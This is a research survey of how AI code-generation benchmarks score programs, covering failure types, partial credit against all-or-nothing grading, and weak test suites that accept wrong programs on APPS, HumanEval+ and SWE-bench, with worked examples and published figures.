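Only the 34 tasks in the last row had a valid test run. In the other 180, or 84% of the zeros, the package never got far enough for its behaviour to affect the score. It's fairer to blame the model for an import error here than in pylint-4551, because the interface was part of the task and the tests also served as a specification. This doesn't apply to the 35 environment problems. If all 35 runs had worked and earned some credit, the zero-score rate would have been 34.3%. Some would probably have scored zero anyway, so the rate without environment problems lies between 34.3% and 41.0%.

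Short tasks have a different mix of failures. Sharifloo and colleagues ran their six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and found 114 that every model failed. BigCodeBench-Hard supplied 76 of these and LiveCodeBench 35, while HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, supplied only three between them. A task could show several patterns of failure:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 |
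| Task mistaken for another type of problem | 45 |
| Formatting mistake | 42 |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 |

None of these four patterns is a failure to run. The researchers counted a task as failed if the program missed even one test, so the 114 tasks don't show how often programs failed every test. Of the four patterns, formatting mistakes are the most likely to make a program fail every test, and 32 of the 42 were in BigCodeBench-Hard, where the task descriptions were often too vague.

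Contest judges give each failed program a verdict, and several studies have published counts of these verdicts. The figures below for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o come from Jha and Jha's experiment with a written plan before the code. The DeepSeek-R1 figures come from *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025), which used 80 contest problems.

| Model | Programs | Failed | Wrong answer | Compile error | Runtime error | Time limit |
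|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 315 | 115 | 80 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 315 | 199 | 183 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 75 | 63 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

A program that doesn't compile fails every test, so the rate of total failure is at least the rate of compile errors. That is about 10% of programs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for GPT-4o and 9% for DeepSeek-R1. The true rates of total failure could be much higher, since a program marked "wrong answer" may have failed one test or all of them.

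Sayeedi and colleagues found a rather different breakdown when they tested 12 models on NP-complete problems. Runtime errors made up 44.1% of the failures, wrong answers 33.2% and timeouts 22.7%. Malformed or truncated code caused 46.5% of the runtime errors. But these figures count failed test cases rather than failed programs, so they overstate the share of programs that crash. A program that can't run fails every test in its suite, while a nearly correct program may fail only one.

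### Whether scores pile up at 0 and 1

If all the tests for a task always passed or failed together, every pass fraction would be 0 or 1. But *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* found that 47.2% of the programs a small model wrote during training, mostly for contest-style problems, passed some tests but not all. This figure excludes every group of 16 attempts at a problem in which all the attempts scored the same, including those in which every attempt failed completely or every attempt succeeded. Among all the programs, the share that passed only some tests was probably lower, and the shares that passed none or all were probably higher.

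Many whole programs fail all or nearly all of their tests, and few pass nearly all of them. In Yang and colleagues' histogram of ProgramBench results, the largest bin holds the roughly 18% of programs that pass at most 5% of their tests. The rest are spread roughly evenly until the numbers fall towards the top, where fewer than 5% of programs pass more than 90% of their tests. On the 522 packages, GPT-5.6-terra scored zero on 41.0%, matched the original package on 8.8% and scored in between on the remaining half. The 18% and 41.0% figures aren't quite comparable, because Jin and colleagues also give a zero to runs without a valid result, and ProgramBench's lowest bin includes programs that pass a few tests.

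### From meaningless code to unfinished programs

Early code models wrote an answer in one go and couldn't test it, and some of their code had little to do with the task. In the 2024 study of HumanEval errors, meaningless code made up between 7% and 25% of the wrong solutions from the four weaker models, which included InCoder and StarCoder. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none. Meaningless code and answers consisting only of comments were the two errors that most often led to total failure. Some of this code ran without crashing. For a task that involved sorting digits and spelling out their names, CodeGen-16B wrote a valid function that always returns an empty list.

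Current agents can compile and run their code before they submit it, which removes many total failures. With a single attempt and no feedback, GPT-5.6-terra scored zero on 57.1% of the 522 packages, compared with 41.0% when it could revise its code after seeing test results. The failures that remain tend to be harder to fix. *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment* (2026) examined failures that persisted after the researchers had taken steps to make the generated code fit its environment. For GPT-5, 40.62% of these were logic errors. Others included missing files, unfinished code and parts of a program that called each other with the wrong arguments.

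Agents differ a lot in how much they revise. On ProgramBench, GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed existing files an average of 18.3 times per run. Running out of time explains few of the low scores, since the agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs.

Running the code also reveals only some kinds of fault. An agent will notice a syntax error in a file it has written, but the largest group of GPT-5.6-terra's zero scores came from modules it never wrote.

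## Partial credit and what it does to averages and rankings

About half of the 522 packages that GPT-5.6-terra rebuilt for Jin and colleagues worked only partly. These averaged about 46% of full marks on the researchers' measure. All-or-nothing grading would give them all zeros. With partial credit, their scores depend on the rule used, and the fraction of tests passed is only one of several such rules.

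### One program, six scores

Suppose the task is to write a command-line tool that reads a table from a file and can print it, sort its rows and add up its columns. A program does most of this but can't add up columns and fails one sorting test.

| Behaviour | Tests | Passed | Subtask points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting bad input | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Printing a table | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Sorting rows | 26 | 25 | 30 |
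| Adding up columns | 4 | 0 | 30 |

The program passes 95 of the 100 tests. Depending on the rule, its score is anything from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | five tests fail | 0 |
| Subtask points | (10 + 30) / 100 | 0.40 |
| Weighted tests | (1 + 1 + 25/26 + 0) / 4 | 0.74 |
| Rescaled fraction | (95 − 20) / (100 − 20) | 0.94 |
| Pass fraction | 95 / 100 | 0.95 |
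| 95% threshold | 95% is enough | 1 |

A threshold rule counts the task as solved once the fraction of tests passed reaches a set level, such as the 95% required for ProgramBench's "almost resolved" label. Our program only just reaches 95% with a whole feature missing, and one more failed test would drop its score from 1 to 0. On a suite with fewer than 20 tests, a 95% threshold is the same as the all-or-nothing rule, because a single failure puts the program below it.

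Weighting gives test c a weight w<sub>c</sub>. With r<sub>c</sub> = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weights in the example make each of the four behaviours count for a quarter of the score, so one column test counts as much as ten printing tests. The score no longer depends on how many tests each behaviour has, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one behaviour and how much weight to give it.

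The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, splits each problem's points, usually 100, among subtasks. A program typically earns a subtask's points only by passing every test in it, so our program loses 30 points for one wrong answer in sorting. All-or-nothing grading is the extreme case where a single subtask contains all the tests, and the pass fraction is the opposite extreme, where every test is its own subtask. If the subtasks match the clusters of tests that fail together, the points show which behaviours work.

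### Subtracting what an empty program passes

The rescaled fraction corrects for tests that a program can pass without doing anything. In the example, 20 of the tests for bad input check only that no table appears, so a dummy program, which does nothing useful, passes all 20.

Jin and colleagues therefore ran the tests on an empty package and on the original source code as well as on the model's package. If the three pass n<sub>empty</sub>, n<sub>original</sub> and n<sub>model</sub> tests, the score is

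$$\text{rescaled fraction}=\frac{n_{\text{model}}-n_{\text{empty}}}{n_{\text{original}}-n_{\text{empty}}}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

The empty package passed at least one test on 87 of the 522 tasks. On 52 of these, the tests checked things like version strings or data files and never used the code the model had to write. On 21, the suite counted tests that were skipped or had nothing to run as passes. On the other 14, the tests used helper files that came with the repository.

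The correction changes nothing for most tasks but a great deal for a few. On average, the empty package passed only 2.1% as many tests as the original. For pandera, a data-validation library, the empty package passed 1,577 tests and the original passed 1,807, so a rebuilt version that passed 1,692 would have a pass fraction of 94% but a rescaled score of 50%.

The score that counts as full marks also has to be chosen carefully. An installed copy of markupsafe, a small library for handling text in web pages, passes 79 tests, but 41 of these need a compiled extension that a Python rewrite doesn't have, so a perfect rewrite would score 48% against that copy. Jin and colleagues avoided this by running the original Python files through the same process as the model's files and taking that result as full marks.

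Rescaling works badly when the original passes only a few more tests than the empty package, because each test then changes the score a lot. The researchers left out tasks where the difference was fewer than five tests. The correction also removes only the credit an empty program would get. A tool that copied the file to the screen unchanged might pass some of the 40 printing tests in our example, and those would still count in full.

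### Partial credit for changes to existing code

When a model edits an existing project, most of the tests pass before it does anything. Two recent measures therefore calculate the fraction of tests passed from the fail-to-pass tests alone. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a patch that makes seven of ten such tests pass scores 0.70, although the task still counts as unresolved.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each of which is to take a Python project from one release to the next by following the release notes. An average task has 874 tests, of which about 81 are fail-to-pass, so a patch that changes nothing passes about 91% of all tests. The paper's partial-credit score, Fix Rate, is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. A patch that fixed 70 of 81 fail-to-pass tests and broke one pass-to-pass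 test would score 0, whereas it would score 0.86 without that condition.

Le and colleagues reasonably argue that an upgrade should not break what already worked. But this condition brings back all-or-nothing grading through the roughly 790 old tests. A model that did most of the work but broke one thing can get a Fix Rate of zero, the same as a model that achieved nothing. The researchers suggest looking at progress and breakage separately when diagnosing failures.

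### Pooling tests or averaging tasks

Once each task has a score, someone has to combine the scores. Pooling all the tests, instead of averaging over tasks, favours the tasks with the most tests, and this can reverse a ranking. Take a benchmark with one task of 20 tests and one of 980:

| | Small task | Large task | Average over tasks | All tests pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 75% | 51% |
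| Model B | 4 of 20 | 784 of 980 | 50% | 79% |

In real benchmarks, the number of tests per task varies enough to affect a pooled score. The largest SWE-EVO task has 8,552 tests, about a fifth of the benchmark's total, so pooling would give it as much weight as ten average tasks.

To check the effect of pooling, Jin and colleagues weighted each task by how many more tests the original package passes than an empty one. This amounts to pooling all the tests that an empty package fails. GPT-5.6-terra's score fell from 0.318 to 0.270, and its score with LEGO, the researchers' own system for reusing software components, fell from 0.513 to 0.464. The gap between the two scores hardly changed (0.195 to 0.194), probably because both setups did worse on large packages. Comparing a pooled score from one paper with a task average from another would be riskier.

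A less visible choice is which tests to count. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents write a repository together, and evaluates it on the 104 tasks of *NL2Repo-Bench* with five attempts at each. As with pylint-4551, the test runner can miss every test in a file that fails to load. In 85 of the 520 attempts, the code passed every test the runner found, but those tests made up only 64% of the full suite on average. Dividing by the number of tests found would count those 85 attempts as perfect and give a strict score of 16%. The researchers divided by the full number of tests, which gave a strict score of zero.

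### The APPS results of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues published both scores for four models on 5,000 test problems: 1,000 introductory, 3,000 at job-interview level and 1,000 from competitions. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Introductory, average | Introductory, strict | Interview, average | Interview, strict | Competition, average | Competition, strict |
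|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2, 0.1B | 5.64 | 1.00 | 6.93 | 0.33 | 4.37 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 7.40 | 1.30 | 9.11 | 0.70 | 5.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 14.68 | 3.90 | 9.85 | 0.57 | 6.54 | 0.00 |

No model solved any competition problems, so the strict score doesn't distinguish between them, but their average pass fractions range from 0.21% to 6.54%. GPT-3's average is easy to interpret because it was the only model without further training on the APPS problems, and about 59% of its programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% for GPT-Neo.

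GPT-Neo's 6.54% is harder to interpret. Some APPS problems only need a YES or NO answer, so even a program that always prints NO would pass some tests. Without a score for such a program, we cannot tell how much of the 6.54% reflects any understanding of the problems.

At interview level, the two scores rank GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-2 differently, but we can learn very little about the models from that. GPT-Neo has the higher average, 9.85% against 9.11%, but the lower strict score, 0.57% against 0.70%, or 17 problems solved against 21 out of 3,000. Two equally good models would often differ by four problems or more, since the standard deviation of such a difference is about six. The 0.74-point gap in the averages may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about half a point if pass fractions vary by about 20 percentage points from problem to problem. When the best of five programs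 was taken for each problem, GPT-2 led on both measures, with an average of 13.84% against 13.19% and 31 problems solved against 24.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the average because strict scores might hide improvement at this level. The Codex researchers ignored it and instead raised near-zero strict scores by sampling more programs. On the competition problems, Codex's strict score rose from 0.02% with one sample to 3.23% with 1,000. This avoids partial credit, but it requires a thousand attempts per problem and measures what a model can do occasionally rather than reliably.

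### Testing the objections

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the most complete recent case against partial credit in *E2E-SWE*, a Meta benchmark of 186 tasks in which an agent builds a whole software project from a written specification. They give credit only for passing every hidden test. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about training in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*. They train a model to rank its own programs, labeling each one only as correct or incorrect.

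Both groups object, correctly, that a fraction partly reflects how somebody wrote the tests. If we added 100 printing tests to our invented suite, the program's pass fraction would rise from 95% to 97.5% with no change to the program. Its strict score would stay at zero, and so would the points for the missing feature. But the strict score also depends on the suite, since tests of new behaviours lower it. The objection is therefore a good reason to group or weight the tests, but a weaker reason to give up partial credit.

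Ding and colleagues add that full resolution gives every task equal weight. The average pass fraction does too, so this is an argument only against pooling tests across tasks.

Another complaint is that easy tests give credit for doing very little. Subtracting an empty program's passes removes the worst cases, as with pandera, but leaves credit for work that is real but trivial. Some researchers give such credit on purpose during training. In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reward a model with 0.2 for the right answer format, 0.2 for code that compiles and up to 0.6 for passing tests. A correctly formatted program that compiles but fails every test earns 0.4. On medium and hard problems they also take the square root of the pass fraction, so passing a quarter of the tests earns half of the 0.6. This reward scheme gives a weak model something to learn from, but it would make a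 strange benchmark score.

I expect most software users would object to partial credit because one failed test can mean a basic fault. Ding and colleagues point out that a missing critical behaviour can make a repository unusable even if many other tests pass.

Our invented program works for someone who only prints tables but not for someone who needs column totals. All-or-nothing grading gives a program zero whether it lacks a feature or misplaces a comma. Subtask points or weights can reflect the difference between these faults if the benchmark's designers know which behaviours are critical.

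Jiao and colleagues are stricter, counting a program that fails an edge case as incorrect. That is the right rule for a label that is supposed to mean "correct", but it doesn't establish whether a model whose programs fail only edge cases is better than one whose programs fail everything. Their training results don't establish this either. One model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 65.4% to 68.5%, but the main experiments all used correct-or-incorrect labels, so they include no comparison with fractional scores. Li and colleagues did use fractional scores, and their result on APPS problems rose from 16.6% to 18.6%, but their models, data and methods were all different from those of Jiao and colleagues.

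### Benchmarks that report both scores

An average partial-credit score doesn't show how many programs passed every test. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) scores 602 Python problems by partial credit alone, with an average of 2.4 tests per problem. The best model it tests, GPT-4.1, gets 90.5%. If every problem had exactly two tests, the share of programs that passed both could be anywhere from 81%, if each failed program passed one test, to 90.5%, if each failed program passed neither.

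With both numbers, a reader can work out how well the failed programs did. Let S be the strict score, A the average pass fraction and m the average pass fraction on the unsolved tasks. Solved tasks contribute 1 each, so

$$A = S + (1-S)\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad m=\frac{A-S}{1-S}$$

The table shows pairs of systems on which the two kinds of score disagree. The partial score is the Fix Rate for SWE-EVO and the rescaled fraction for the 522 packages.

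| Benchmark | Higher partial score | Lower partial score | Order by tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench, 104 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code: 40.2%, 3 solved | Claude Sonnet 4: 37.0%, 5 solved | Reversed |
| NL2Repo-Bench, 104 tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2: 27.6%, 1 solved | Kimi-K2: 22.7%, 3 solved | Reversed |
| NL2Repo-Bench, 520 attempts | CodeTeam: 48.24%, 0 solved | CodeS: 43.25%, 0 solved | Tied |
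| SWE-EVO, 48 tasks | GPT-4.1: 4.65%, 1 solved | gpt-oss-120b: 2.08%, 1 solved | Tied |
| 522 Python packages | Grok-4.3: 17.2%, 16 solved | Claude Haiku 4.5: 14.8%, 19 solved | Reversed |
| APPS, 500 problems | CodeRL+: 33.9%, 91 solved | FixAudit: 25.4%, 92 solved | Reversed |

In all four reversals, the models differ by only one to three solved tasks. The reversals are weak evidence that averages mislead, and better evidence that the number of solved tasks is often too small to rank models. The two scores tend to agree when models solve more tasks. For example, the five best models on the 522 packages rank in the same order on both scores.

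Partial credit is most useful for breaking ties, although it doesn't always add much. On SWE-EVO, gpt-oss-120b's Fix Rate equals its strict score, so it earned practically no partial credit on the 47 tasks it didn't solve. GPT-4.1's lead is worth about 1.2 tasks of credit, which could come from one or two nearly finished upgrades. Le and colleagues warn against reading much into close results on 48 tasks.

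The evidence from *CodeTeam* is stronger. None of the seven systems in the comparison solved a task in 520 attempts, but CodeTeam passed a larger share of the tests than CodeS, an earlier system, on 67 of the 104 tasks and a smaller share on 36. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 300 experiments. A threshold would have shown much less, since only 16 of CodeTeam's attempts passed at least 90% of the tests.

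CodeRL+ and FixAudit are two training methods that Li and colleagues applied to the same small model. The two resulting models solve about the same number of problems, but the formula above gives m = 19% for CodeRL+ and 9% for FixAudit. This means CodeRL+'s failed programs pass about twice as large a share of the tests. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. It may make CodeRL+ preferable for someone who can repair a failed program, but it doesn't help someone who needs a correct one.

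In the same experiments, averages were steadier than strict scores only relative to their size, and that advantage was large only where the strict score was close to zero. The average never had a smaller margin of error in absolute terms. On the 500 APPS problems, the untrained model had a strict score of 16.6% and an average of 27.1%, both with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. On 165 problems from another contest collection, the strict score was 3.0%, with a margin of 2.7 points, and the average was 14.5%, with a margin of 3.7 points.

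Strict scores on whole projects are no longer always that low. Claude Opus 5 solves 22.1% of the NL2Repo-Bench tasks, while the best model in the original experiments solved five of 104. On the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, 13 models have strict scores between 11.7% and 67.7%, a wide enough range to rank most of them without partial credit. Opus 5 has the highest score there, but it fully matched the original on 5.9% of the 522 packages. The two evaluations used different agent software and different tests. A typical task in the benchmark by Ding and colleagues has 38 hidden tests and a specification written to cover them, while a typical package has about 118 tests taken from the original project.

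## Tests that accept wrong programs

All-or-nothing grading is only as strict as its tests. A wrong program that passes every test, called a *false pass*, counts as a solved task and makes the strict score too high.

### Two tests and a lucky guess

The problems in the APPS test set have 21.2 tests on average, but some have only two. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that a model could pass so few by luck, so they checked by hand every GPT-Neo program that had passed a problem with two or three tests. Eight of the 12 programs that passed two tests were wrong, as was one of the six that passed three.

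Luck could plausibly explain why wrong programs pass the tests for YES-or-NO problems in APPS. A program that answers at random passes two tests one time in four, three tests one time in eight, and 20 tests about once in a million attempts. If the answer is a long number, guessing hardly ever works, even with only two tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless put their false-positive rate below 1%, because they divided by the number of wrong programs rather than the number of accepted ones. On the 890 test-set problems with two tests each, GPT-Neo wrote four correct programs and 886 wrong ones. The tests accepted eight of the wrong programs, or 0.9%. Both figures are right. GPT-Neo wrote so many wrong programs that the 0.9% accepted still outnumbered the correct ones two to one.

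In general, let a be the share of programs that are correct and m the share of wrong programs that the tests miss. If the tests never reject a correct program, then

$$\text{strict score}=a+(1-a)\,m$$

If a suite misses 10% of wrong programs, a model that is right 5% of the time scores 14.5%, and about two-thirds of its passes are false. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 91%, and about 1% of its passes are false. The suite greatly overstates how often the weak model is right but is nearly accurate for the strong one. In practice, the miss rate also varies by model, since tests are less likely to catch a program that is almost right than one that is hopeless.

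### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

More tests help only if they check something new. HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that turns its result into a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. One of the original tests uses the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and the answer still comes out as 2, 3, 4 because Python happens to order small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the 8 comes first and the answer is wrong.

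Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found this error with EvalPlus, their tool for adding tests to a benchmark. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 difficult new inputs for the task.
2. A script makes about 1,000 more by changing these slightly. It adds 1 to a number, for instance, or repeats an item in a list.
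3. The script discards inputs that the task doesn't allow. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote conditions by hand, such as n > 0.
4. The reference solution and the model's program both run on every input, and any difference in output counts as a failed test.

This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6, by the researchers' count, to 764. They called the result HumanEval+.

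The last step requires a correct reference solution, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 had defects. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the task's original tests exposed the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions before using them.

They then graded 26 models on both suites. The table shows results for six of them, with one program per task, generated by taking the model's most probable next word at each step.

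| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 19% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |

The paper's abstract reports that the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. The 19.3% figure is for pass@1 from random samples. These drops are relative, so a fall in score from 10% to 8% would count as a 20% drop, although it is only two percentage points.

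Liu and colleagues also found that some models ranked differently on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval, and Phind-CodeLlama trailed it, but both beat it on HumanEval+. SantaCoder overtook InCoder-6.7B, and Vicuna-7B overtook InCoder-1.3B. The margins are small, with WizardCoder-CodeLlama leading ChatGPT by two problems. When the researchers estimated pass@1 from random samples, which is a steadier measure, all four pairs had the same order on both suites. The evidence that weak tests inflated the scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they distorted the ranking.

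### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check their own fixes, without considering all the other ways a patch could go wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two early audits. In one, a manual analysis of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the tests. The other covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that, on average, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

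In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests to find false passes. They ran each new test on the reference solution and on patches that had already passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case.

One example comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two columns of data, x and y. An IBM agent's patch removes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then have different lengths. The patch passes the original test, which has missing values in both columns. It fails an added test that has missing values only in x, because removing them leaves the columns with different lengths.

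The extra tests showed that the test suites were weak for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, the suites were weak for 23 tasks, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed on them were wrong.

The grading script also accepted wrong programs because it sometimes misread the printed log of test results. When the entry for one test ran over two lines, the script treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After repairing the script, Yu and colleagues found 79 accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified that should have failed, almost as many as their new tests had caught. Together, the new tests and the repaired script changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and left the top two agents tied for first place.

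*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, found far more false passes. It used GPT-5 to write tests in two stages. The first stage adds tests for lines that the fix affects but no existing test runs. In the second, GPT-5 writes subtly wrong patches that still pass, then writes tests to catch them. The researchers ran both sets of added tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

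| Added tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in percentage points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 | 0.82 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' order had not changed. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-placed agent lost only 12 percentage points and moved up to first. The top five had been within 2.4 points of one another, so their original order meant little.

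The 30 agents averaged 73.6% with the original tests and 59.0% with the revised ones. If 59.0% of the patches were correct, the formula above implies that the original tests accepted about 36% of the wrong ones. In APPS, the tests for two-test problems accepted only 0.9% of GPT-Neo's wrong programs. SWE-bench has many more tests per task, but modern agents' wrong patches mostly work, so they are much harder to catch.

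The 36% depends on whether the 2,184 rejected patches are really wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, in 53 tasks, some tests required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected those tests before computing the results in the table. If the 53 tasks get no added tests, 1,683 patches (15.2%) still fail, and the average fall is 11.22 points. This estimate is more cautious but still relies on the researchers' judgment of their own tests.

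Some of the remaining cases are arguable too. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches don't, and they fail an added test in which the password isn't text. An integer password would crash these patches, but the request, as the paper summarises it, was only to use a different function and an environment variable.

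Harder benchmarks can also have weak tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark in several programming languages, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 16.46 points on average. But the researchers chose only from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so scores had more room to fall than they would in a sample of all the tasks.

### Measuring the strength of a test suite

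The simplest measure is *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Code that never runs is code that the tests can't check, so low coverage is a bad sign. High coverage proves much less. Here is a correct version of the `is_prime` function:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % i for i in range(2, n))
```

The second line returns True if n is above 1 and no number from 2 to n − 1 divides it. Any single test runs the whole function, so line coverage is 100% even if the suite never tries a number below 2. A test that ignores the function's answer also adds as much coverage as one that compares it with the right answer.

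*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect bugs. A tool copies the reference solution many times, makes one small change to each copy, and counts how many copies fail the tests. If `range(2, n)` becomes `range(3, n)`, the function gives a wrong answer only for 4. Tests with the inputs 6, 11 and 101 would miss this bug, and adding the input 4 would catch it. Some changes don't create a bug, though. With `range(2, n - 1)` the function is correct for every number, so a suite shouldn't lose credit for accepting it. In the SWE-ABS project, three language models voted on whether each altered patch still did the same thing as the reference solution.

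A third measure is the share of known wrong programs that the tests reject. These programs contain mistakes that people or models have made, whereas planted bugs may not resemble real ones.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of cutting HumanEval+'s 764 tests per task down to a small set. The small set had to run the same branches of the code, catch the same planted bugs, or catch the same wrong programs as the full set. When they graded a model, they used only other models' wrong programs to choose the tests. Each small set also kept the original HumanEval tests.

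| Tests used | Average per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen by planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen by known wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

About 14 tests per task, chosen because they caught known wrong programs, reproduced most of the fall in scores. Tests chosen for code coverage reproduced little of it, even though they ran every branch that the full suite ran.

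The SWE-ABS results support the same conclusion. The first tests GPT-5 wrote lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches brought it to 14.56.

The share of wrong programs that a test suite catches depends on which wrong programs it is run on, so two suites can be compared on this measure only if they are run on the same ones. Luo and colleagues had 13 language models write tests by five methods, and even the best combination of model and method caught only about 60% of the wrong programs in TC-Bench. TC-Bench leaves out programs that almost any test would catch, so the 83% that Ma and colleagues got with random inputs doesn't show that random inputs are the better method.

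### What one more test does to a score

Under all-or-nothing grading, adding a test can never raise a score, because a program that already failed another test still gets 0. A program that had passed every test drops to 0 if it fails the new one. Pass@k can't rise either, because the number of samples that pass every test can't increase. If every test is valid, meaning that a correct program would pass it, the strict score is an upper limit on the share of correct programs, and each new valid test can bring the score closer to that share.

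Adding tests can raise or lower partial credit. The extra printing tests raised the invented table program's pass fraction above 95%, but adding one test that the program fails would instead lower it to 95/101, or 94.06%. A developer could therefore strengthen a suite with valid tests and see the average pass fraction rise.

The rule for strict scores applies only to added tests. Correcting a bad test can raise a score, because programs it had wrongly rejected may now pass. A lower score also isn't evidence of a better suite, because an unfair test lowers strict scores just as a good one does. The 53 faulty SWE-ABS tasks would have looked like successes if nobody had read the tests.

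### Passing the tests and still not good enough

Even a suite that catches every wrong program checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and changes no more than it needs to. To test how much this matters, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

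The study covered 95 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They weren't told which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards change, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

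After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Some of the rejected patches were false passes, because the maintainers found that they didn't fix the issue or that they broke other code. Others worked and were rejected only for their quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. METR also found that scores under maintainer review had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

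The review differed from normal practice in ways that push the result in both directions. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human developers normally can. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would usually have asked for. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from 2025.

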